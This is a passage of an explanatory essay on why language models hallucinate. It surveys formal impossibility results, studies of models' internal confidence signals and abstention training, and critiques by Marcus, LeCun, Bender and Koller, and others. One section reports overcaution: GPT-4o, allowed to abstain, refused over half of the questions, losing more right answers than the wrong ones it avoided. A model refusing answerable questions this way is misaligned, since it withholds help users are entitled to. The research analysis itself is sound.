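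The proof uses a deliberately trivial method that memorises question-and-answer pairs up to a certain length and returns a blank for everything else. Since very long questions are rare, enough data will cover nearly everything users ask. But the amount needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters.

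Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without some assumption about how language works. They use the memorising program to argue that the diagonal argument can't be what makes hallucination a practical problem, so the cause must be the data or the algorithm. They don't propose using the program in practice.

This proof treats a blank as a hallucination. If a blank counts as an abstention instead, the memorising program never hallucinates, however little data it has. The theorem then describes how the share of questions it can answer grows with more data. The assumption about where questions come from is also generous, because people ask about events after training ended.

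### How much can a model answer if it must never be wrong?

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a mistake. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) examines how much a model can answer without error when the questions are yes-or-no and it may also abstain.

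In arithmetic, for example, some statements can be proved from the standard axioms, some can be disproved, and some can be neither proved nor disproved. Suppose a program always replied by saying yes, saying no or abstaining, and said yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one. The statements it said yes to would then form a computable set containing every provable statement and no disprovable ones. Logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists. So a program that always replies and is never wrong must sometimes abstain even on statements that have a proof or a disproof.

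The limit applies only to a program that must always reply. A program that searched for a proof and a disproof at the same time would eventually settle every statement that has either, but it would run forever on the rest. The limit also disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can answer every question correctly.

Imamura does not claim a new computability theorem and says explicitly that this worst-case result does not estimate real hallucination rates. The result shows that avoiding every error can require leaving some questions unanswered, but it does not show how many ordinary questions would have to go unanswered.

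### Validity against breadth

A related trade-off concerns what a model can write, rather than which questions it can answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study it as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A "language" here is an infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements about some subject. An adversary secretly chooses one language, K, from a numbered, possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a string that hasn't appeared yet, and it gets no feedback on whether that string belongs to K. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to K.

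Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can succeed for every such list. This is surprising, because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that for many lists no algorithm can work out *which* language the strings come from. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the strings so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from a candidate far down the chain. Eventually the chain includes K, and the candidate the algorithm generates from is contained in K. But that candidate may cover less and less of K.

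Kalavasis and colleagues ask whether a generator can avoid this narrowing. Their two requirements concern the range of strings that a trained generator could possibly output:

- **Consistency:** as training examples accumulate, the chance that the range includes an invalid string, or one already in the training data, falls to zero.
- **Breadth:** as training examples accumulate, the chance that the range includes every valid string not in the training data rises to one.

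They prove that if Gold's task is impossible on a list, no generator that writes one token at a time can meet both requirements for that list. An example adapted from one Kleinberg and Mullainathan use for Gold's task shows why. The candidates are "all whole numbers from −1 up", "all whole numbers from −2 up" and so on without end, plus "all whole numbers".

The adversary reveals numbers from −1 up until the generator's range contains nothing below −1. This must happen eventually, because otherwise the generator would keep hallucinating if the true language were "from −1 up". The adversary then reveals −2 and continues until the range contains nothing below −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the true language is "all whole numbers", yet the generator keeps ruling out nearly all the negative ones. It could always avoid hallucinating by producing only positive numbers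 larger than any it had seen, but then it would never produce a negative number.

The result assumes that the generator sees only valid examples. If it also sees invalid examples labelled as such, it can meet both requirements for every numbered list, which Kalavasis and colleagues take as support for human feedback in post-training. In the example, learning that −5 is valid and −6 is not shows which candidate is right. A finite list of candidates also removes the trade-off, because enough examples will identify the right one.

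The requirements also don't depend on how often a generator produces each string. A standard LLM gives every token a nonzero probability, so unless a program excludes the unlikely ones, the model could in principle output any string. It would then fail the consistency requirement even if its chance of stating a falsehood were negligible.

Later work uses a less strict measure of breadth. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) puts the strings of K in order and measures what fraction of them the generator produces. For Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm, this fraction can fall to zero. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes an algorithm that always achieves at least one half while remaining valid in the long run. The only reason no algorithm can guarantee more is that the adversary can reveal the other half first. Validity and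 breadth still conflict when breadth is "local", and how broadly a valid generator can generate remains the central question in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines, so that the more plausible a string is, the sooner the generator has to produce it. On some lists, any generator that eventually stops hallucinating can then guarantee only a fraction of zero. A generator whose hallucination rate shrinks towards zero without reaching it can guarantee one half if the deadlines are loose enough. For example, if the string in position i is due by step i², the hallucination rate can't shrink faster than about 1/√t after t outputs, which is roughly one in a thousand after a million outputs. In this setting, breadth requires some hallucination, but the rate becomes negligible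 over time.

### From theorem to headline

heise online's *OpenAI Paper* reported that even OpenAI considers chatbots without hallucinations impossible, while adding that there is a way out. Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a library guide, calls hallucinations inevitable and cites an article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". Suzuki and colleagues mention a journalist who used the diagonal theorem to argue that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

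The OpenAI headline leaves out the restriction to base models. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues even describe some models as eliminating hallucinations on simple tests by getting nearly everything right. The diagonal theorem applies equally to GPT-5.5, which has an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, and Gemini 4 Argon, which has a 4% rate, so it can't explain the difference between them or put a minimum on either rate.

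The theorems rule out a guarantee that a model will answer every possible question and never be wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that LLMs should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as human control. The advice is sensible, but measured error rates support it much better than the theorem does, because the theorem applies equally to the software that helps land aircraft.

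An impossibility theorem is more useful in practice when it bounds the error rate on a specific, ordinary task, as the proof about trigram models did. Neither the diagonal argument nor the trade-off between consistency and breadth gives a comparable bound for any question that people ask a modern LLM.

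## Do models register what they do not know, and can they be trained to say so?

Better rewards can stop a model from guessing only if it has some information about which of its answers are guesses, such as internal activity that differs between facts it can recall and facts it can't. If it has that information, hallucination would be a failure to use or report it, which better training could fix. The problem would be deeper if the model had no way to tell its guesses from what it knows.

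Most studies of this question score a signal, such as the model's stated confidence, by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. It does not measure calibration. A model that reports 98% confidence in every right answer and 97% in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, even though it is far too confident in its wrong answers.

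### Asking the model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In one method, they had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was "True" or "False". P(True) is the probability the model gave to "True". Across trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school mathematics and programming, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this gap was wider for larger models.

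The method performed poorly without worked examples in the prompt, and P(True) usually stayed close to 50%. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are by definition ones it finds plausible. Replacing one option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

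In a second method, the model predicts whether it will answer correctly before it answers. The researchers added a small output to the network for P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, and trained the whole model to predict it. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". If the model predicts q, the training loss on that question is −20 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals the model's success rate, 20/30.

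On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It also responded to information in the prompt, although it was trained only on questions without supporting text. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

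P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone rather than what a particular model has learned. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. Among questions that only one model answered correctly, each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right. So P(IK) does reflect what the particular model has learned, but only slightly. This limitation hardly matters for many purposes, since a model that declines hard questions will avoid many errors. It matters more for facts such as a person's birthday, which may be in one model's training text but not in another's.

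Post-training can distort a model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Anthropic's chat-trained versions of these models looked badly calibrated, but dividing the network's raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. If a model gives one answer 99% and the only other answer 1%, the adjustment lowers the 99% to about 86%. The adjustment adds no information, so the chat models must still have had much of what they needed to be calibrated.

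### Measuring how much the answers disagree

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this variation to identify confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their test needs no training and does not ask the model about itself.

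A program samples ten answers to the same question. A language model then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The program then computes the entropy of the groups, which in the simplest version is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as 3 July six times, 15 June twice, and 1 January and 9 March once each. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 1.09. Other sets of answers would give these values:

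| Ten answers | Share of each meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The right date, worded ten different ways | 1 | 0 |
| Four dates, as above | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.09 |
| Ten different dates | 0.1 each | 2.30 |
| The same wrong date ten times | 1 | 0 |

A developer can choose a cut-off and have the system decline any question that scores above it. The grouping step is essential because the first row would also score 2.30 if the program counted exact wordings.

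Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. They also tested it on longer text, using biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with little online coverage. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether GPT-4 answered them consistently. The method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

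The method flags some correct answers as confabulations and misses some real confabulations. For example, one model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Entropy measures whether the answers agree with each other, not whether they are true, so it cannot distinguish an error that the model repeats every time from knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover misconceptions learned from training text or systematic failures of reasoning. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar describes the most dangerous failures as those in which a system is "confident and systematic".

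Lure answers often fall into this category. Most of the models Wunderlich tested on the car wash question were wrong in all ten runs, so the entropy of their choices was zero. A detector that catches many invented birthdays would have flagged none of those answers. This is another reason to doubt that hallucinations and reflection failures share a cause.

For invented facts, though, the results favour the view that models contain information about their own ignorance that their answers do not express. The probabilities showed the uncertainty, but a reader could not have detected it from a single fluent answer.

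### Known names, unknown names and refusals

The internal activity of models suggests where some of this information comes from. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features. Only a few features are active at once, so researchers can often work out what each one responds to.

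The researchers asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

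To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed their strength while the chat version of Gemma answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but preventing the model from representing the "unknown" direction reduced them a lot. Random features served as a comparison. The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and their effects were weaker in two larger models.

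When Gemma answers a factual question, certain components called attention heads attend to the name in the question and retrieve facts associated with it. As part of the mechanism, the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had never learned to refuse. Fine-tuning for chat apparently connected this existing signal to refusal. That fits an incentive shortfall well, since pretraining produced the signal and post-training determined how the model used it. But the connection was incomplete. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

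Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. By their account, the model declines to answer by default. VentureBeat quotes the researchers as saying that a question about something familiar activates features that inhibit this default. In one experiment, described in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had made up. When they injected a signal of familiarity, the model began to hallucinate.

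This suggests how a fabrication can arise without any tampering. If a model has seen a name often enough to recognise it but has not learned the fact in question, familiarity switches off the refusal and the model makes up an answer. This would fit a result from HalluHard, where models hallucinated more about obscure real papers and artworks than about invented ones. An obscure real title may be just familiar enough to switch off the refusal that an invented title leaves in place. HalluHard did not look inside the models, so this link between the two studies is plausible but not demonstrated.

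It also shows that the signal is limited, because a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person or thing named. Some questions, such as those in BullshitBench or the bat-and-ball problem, contain no unfamiliar name, so they would not trigger this mechanism.

### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A signal that predicts a model's errors might not influence its decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. They first recorded each model's confidence when it had to choose one of four answers. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

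GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had told it to use a threshold.

Correlation alone doesn't show that confidence causes the decision to abstain, so the researchers intervened in Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between 25 questions it answered with high confidence and 25 it answered with low confidence, all correctly. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with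 the strongest push towards high confidence.

The difference in activity used for the intervention may encode a tendency to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers selected the 50 questions by ranking them by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. If it does, the intervention would be expected to change how often the model abstains. Their finding that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect has the same problem, because their measure of the shift includes the probability of abstaining.

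A further experiment instructed models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, an explicit threshold much like the one that the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues would require. Raising T made all four models in the main analysis abstain more, but they did not follow the instruction exactly. A model that followed it perfectly would switch between answering and abstaining at T = c, where c is its confidence in per cent. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when T was roughly 1.80c − 97.6.

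| GPT-4o's confidence | Switching point if it followed the instruction | Actual switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

When GPT-4o was 80% confident and was told to answer if it was more than 46% sure, it still abstained half the time. It also shifted gradually between abstaining and answering. DeepSeek's model weighted its confidence and the threshold almost equally, while Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight.

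The wording of the prompt also mattered. The prompt used for GPT-4o had hardly any effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Another model wrote 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain in more than 80% of cases at a threshold of 100%. A signal that can control behaviour may therefore have almost no effect under one phrasing of an instruction. It seems training could fix this.

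### Training for confidence and abstention

Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards give a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. A developer can change this with the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is:

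p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.70 if the model reports 100% confidence and 0.21 if it reports 30%. When a right answer also earns 1 point, the combined reward doesn't favor bad answers given with low confidence. If the model reports q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

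Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) with a similar penalty, although they added a separate prediction and did not change how the model answered.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models so that their reports of what they know match their answers. It compares a model's response to a direct question with its response when first asked whether it knows the answer. The original model correctly named lignite when asked directly which type of coal is brown and fibrous, but answered that it didn't know when first asked whether it knew. After training, it answered correctly both ways. In another example, the original model answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when first asked whether it knew. The trained model declined to answer both times.

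These examples show that the original model's claims about its knowledge depended on how it was asked, and that training can remove such contradictions. But a model that claimed to know nothing and declined every question would also be consistent, so a full test has to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

Developers already train commercial models to refuse. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, examples encouraging refusals improved the model's factuality scores. Choosing those examples is hard because the questions a model should refuse differ from model to model. Kumaran and colleagues describe one solution, by Tjandra and colleagues, that computes semantic entropy during fine-tuning and uses it to teach the model to abstain. This method doesn't require an answer key, but it presumably also teaches the model to keep giving any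 wrong answer it already gives consistently.

### How many right answers do refusals cost?

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, and got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. It therefore lost about 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid about 23 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 69.1%, only 5.4 percentage points higher than when it had to answer them all.

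Random refusals give a useful baseline, because they show what a model with no information about its errors would achieve. The table applies it to three comparisons, the last of which uses the SimpleQA results for two of OpenAI's small reasoning models:

| Change, per 100 questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Same number of refusals at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the option to abstain | 34 | 23 | 36 lost, 21 avoided |
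| Gemma 3 27B, steered from high to low confidence | 30 | 29 | 32 lost, 28 avoided |
| From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini | 2 | 49 | 12 lost, 39 avoided |

GPT-4o and Gemma were barely better than chance at choosing which questions to refuse. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-4o's refusals would have lowered its net score from 27 to 17. They would have raised the score only if the penalty were more than about 1.5 points.

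The prompt may be partly responsible. It included a warning to GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct option. The multiple-choice format also made guessing easier. For example, "Golden Gate" was a wrong option for a question about who won an engineering award.

These results are hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.90 that Kumaran and colleagues report for GPT-4o's confidence on a separate set of questions. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC that high means that answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence should give about 94% accuracy, not the observed 69%. Either GPT-4o's abstentions made little use of the information in its probabilities, or the 0.90 overstates how much information they contained.

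The trade-off between avoiding errors and losing right answers is much better for OpenAI's models. The newer model may also have been able to answer questions that the older one couldn't, which would hide some of the right answers it lost by refusing. Still, the comparison shows that errors can fall a lot without a large fall in right answers.

### Where the signal is weak or missing

Confidence learned on one subject doesn't always carry over to another. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and then on four kinds of task, with these AUROC scores for the largest model:

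| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia transferred very well to arithmetic but poorly to story completion, where the model gave nearly everything a low confidence score. Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would give. The last row is the most encouraging, because the version with broader training did better on school mathematics, which neither version had trained on. But the broader training also shifted confidence errors on those problems from mostly too low to too high.

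Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in the classifier they trained on internal states. It performed worse when the test questions came from a different source than the training questions. This is a practical problem for any company that uses one set of questions to train a model to abstain and then sells it to people who ask other kinds of questions.

Models' stated confidence can also be less informative than the probabilities they assign to their answers. On a set of two-choice general knowledge questions, Hou and colleagues found that the stated confidence of 54 open-weight models had an average AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people. The models' probabilities did about as well as human confidence. In a separate task, where models could place a high or low wager on each answer, 37 of the 54 always placed the same wager, including some that answered accurately. These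 models had useful information that they didn't express, as one would expect from an incentive shortfall.

Gemma 3 27B is a harder case. Kumaran and colleagues looked for signs of correctness in its internal activity just before it answered, and their best AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.62 for its output probabilities. The confidence that influenced Gemma's abstentions was therefore only loosely related to whether it was right, and training it to act on that confidence more faithfully would not help much. However, the search used linear methods, which can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Ferrando and colleagues got a higher AUROC, 0.732, using a single feature to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in a smaller Gemma model, on simpler questions about films, cities and songs. That feature also responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in ordinary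 text.

Some errors may come with no sign of uncertainty, because a model can store a popular myth in the same way as a fact. Its answers will then agree with each other, the names will be familiar, and its confidence will be high. People can be just as confident that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents. Better reporting of confidence can't fix such errors, but a search can expose the myth and a quick subtraction can expose the wrong price.

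## What are the arguments for and against a structural gap?

A web search or a quick subtraction would catch many of the errors that models make confidently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has warned about hallucination in neural networks since 2001, thinks LLMs miss these errors because they have no record of facts to check against. Yann LeCun instead blames the way LLMs write one token at a time, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller blame learning from text alone, and Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater blame an indifference to truth. Since these critics disagree about what is missing, a good reply to one may not answer the others.

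### Marcus: no record of the facts

Marcus, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), discusses a biography of the actor Harry Shearer written by Google's AI Overviews. Shearer is American and played the bassist Derek Smalls in *This Is Spinal Tap*. The biography called him British and named the bassist David Stanhill. Marcus suggests that "British" got in because the word often appears near words for actors and comedians. His argument runs roughly as follows:

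1. An LLM learns which words tend to occur together. It doesn't keep a record of facts that it could look up.
2. It produces true and false statements by the same process, and no other process compares them with the facts.
3. It will therefore produce some falsehoods even if all its training text is true.

Marcus adds in *Humans versus machines* that the same process lets LLMs generalise and causes them to hallucinate. If so, developers can't simply remove hallucinations and keep the ability to generalise.

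The conclusion is close to what Kalai and colleagues proved for base models. But the second premise is too strong, because researchers have found internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and affect whether a model answers. Those signals are much cruder than a fact-check, but they do more than associate words.

Marcus also denies that LLMs have a world model, an internal picture of things and the rules they follow. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* reports research in which even the best LLMs tested did not form a true model of the world and its rules. They could therefore fail unexpectedly on tasks similar to ones they had managed. Failures on altered puzzles fit that description well.

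His own remedy, a database of records, makes the gap look less structural. He writes that it would be a strong basis for solving the problem, and under the four diagnoses a failure that a database fixes is a missing component. But adding one is harder than it sounds. Communications of the ACM's *Language models wrestle with gaps in understanding* explains that systems usually search a knowledge base by comparing vectors, long lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. If several entries have similar vectors, the system may fetch the wrong one. AI Overviews draws on web search, so the false biography of Shearer came from a system that could already reach the right facts. The biography is therefore good evidence that search alone is not enough, but rather poor evidence about the network without search.

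### LeCun: errors that compound

LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a short mathematical argument. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes it from his slides, and Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, spells out the assumptions:

1. Every token has the same probability, e, of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
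2. These errors are independent of one another.
3. Nothing the model writes later can undo an error.
4. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially towards zero as n grows.

If the error rate per token, e, is 0.1%, the chance of a fully correct answer falls to 50% at about 700 tokens, 37% at 1,000 and under 1% at 5,000. The algebra is right, so any dispute must be about the assumptions.

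LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The assumption greatly affects how many answers are free of errors. Suppose 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each contain 100 errors in total. If the errors fall independently, about 37 answers contain none. If they fall ten to an answer, 90 answers contain none, although the average error rate is the same.

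The third assumption matters even more. Miranda's alternative model moves between two states, on track and off track, and when off track it has some chance r of getting back on track at each token. In the long run, it is on track r/(r + e) of the time. With e at 0.1% and r at 1%, that is 0.01/0.011, or about 91%.

| Length in tokens | Correct, if errors are permanent | On track, if 1% of errors are repaired at each token |
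|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 91% |

The 1% figure is invented, but any recovery rate above zero makes the fall level off at some point. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to real success rates at different lengths, especially for systems with a verifier (a program that checks each step and lets the model go back). Miranda gives no results yet.

Whether recovery helps depends on what the text is for. A mistake in a chain of thought does no harm if the model corrects it before the final answer, but a false date in a biography is still an error even if the next paragraph is accurate. Early errors can also lead to later ones, as when models tested on HalluHard repeated wrong references in later answers. LeCun's formula is therefore a better guide to long factual answers than to long calculations, though even for factual answers e isn't constant.

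Mathematics gives a rough test for calculations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model of that name scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. If a solution takes 10,000 tokens of working, the error rate per token, e, would have to be about one in 400,000 for 97.6% of solutions to be correct under LeCun's formula. Either the network is that accurate, in which case compounding errors rarely spoil a solution of this length, or it makes more mistakes and corrects them.

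When the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether true statements in the training data might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun moved to a different argument. He said developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but far more prompts are possible. A model given a prompt far enough from its training produces nonsense, he said, and the system ends up as "a giant lookup table". His examples of such prompts were ones with random characters added and questions with a few words swapped into another language.

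Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, finds Fridman's suggestion reasonable. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the related point that text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true. Two results that OpenAI published with Astra support this. For over a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. The other result improves a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. It is unclear how much people contributed, and the account is OpenAI's own, but the bound of 186 was new, so Astra could not have looked it up.

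LeCun's claim is better supported if it is only that models do worse on problems unlike their training data. The altered riddles and the rare ciphers both showed this. But that drop in performance can keep shrinking, whereas a lookup table fails completely on anything it doesn't contain.

### Bender and Koller: form without meaning

In *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller ask what a model could learn from text. The paper won a prize at the field's main conference. According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the debate behind the paper began with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

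Their first premise is that meaning connects words to something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to get across. The second is that a language model's training data contains only the words, which they call form. They argue that form alone does not reveal the connection, so a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, whatever its size.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus that is brilliant at statistics. It taps an undersea cable between two islands, each with one person on it. After listening for long enough, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

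LeCun shares the view that intelligence needs some contact with a world. Fridman put to him the common objection that text already contains a lot of information about the world. From enough jokes about people knocking over cups, Fridman said, a reader could work out that cups fall and mugs break. LeCun answered that people don't bother to write down what everybody knows. He also estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerve, at roughly 20 megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. He compared that with the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train an LLM in 2024, a fiftieth as much.

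Comparing the number of bytes in visual input and text proves little, since most visual input repeats what the eye received a moment earlier, while text is already condensed. LeCun's point about unwritten knowledge is stronger. People rarely write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there, and most of the models in Wunderlich's test never chose to drive. But five models chose to drive every time, which would need another explanation if text can't teach this kind of knowledge.

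One explanation is that current models learn from more than form. In post-training, they also learn from people's ratings and from rewards for programs that run and answers that a checker accepts. Many models also train on images. Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained on form alone and accept that other data might supply some of the connection. Their argument may therefore be right about the octopus but not apply to a model trained on the results of running its own code.

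### Hicks, Humphries and Slater: indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that everything an LLM produces, including its accurate statements, is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for the truth. They argue that lying and hallucinating both involve some concern with truth, while an LLM has none because its designers built it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact, not to represent the world accurately.

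They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They think LLM output is at least soft bullshit. They suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT would qualify as a hard bullshitter if its design to appear truthful counts as an intention.

Several philosophers have objected to the word "bullshit". *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* calls it a category error, since Frankfurt's account presupposes an agent who could have cared about the truth. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the account has implausible implications when applied to ChatGPT, and that the word harms education by undermining sensible rules for using such tools.

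*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the reply most relevant to the limits of LLMs. Fisher points out that a mindless system may not say anything, just as wind in the trees doesn't say "shhh", in which case it can hardly be indifferent to what it says. She instead defines bullshit without referring to mental states. A model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. She argues that LLMs can bullshit by this definition but don't have to.

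Fisher's evidence is a pair of ChatGPT replies to a question about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023, ChatGPT told a charming story that included photographers and a good-natured smile. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that the system had begun to check its answers. Two replies are very weak evidence for that, because random sampling or a greater general tendency to decline questions could produce the same change.

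Still, under her definition, indifference to truth is a lack of incentive, which training could change. Hicks and colleagues describe pretraining well, since its objective has no term for truth. A reward that deducts points for false answers adds a crude one.

As an explanation of hallucination, the charge has another weakness in common with Bender and Koller's argument. If a model lacks meaning or concern for truth in everything it writes, it lacks them both when it names the capital of France correctly and when it invents a court case, so something else must explain why it gets one right and the other wrong.

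### A lapse or a lack of ability?

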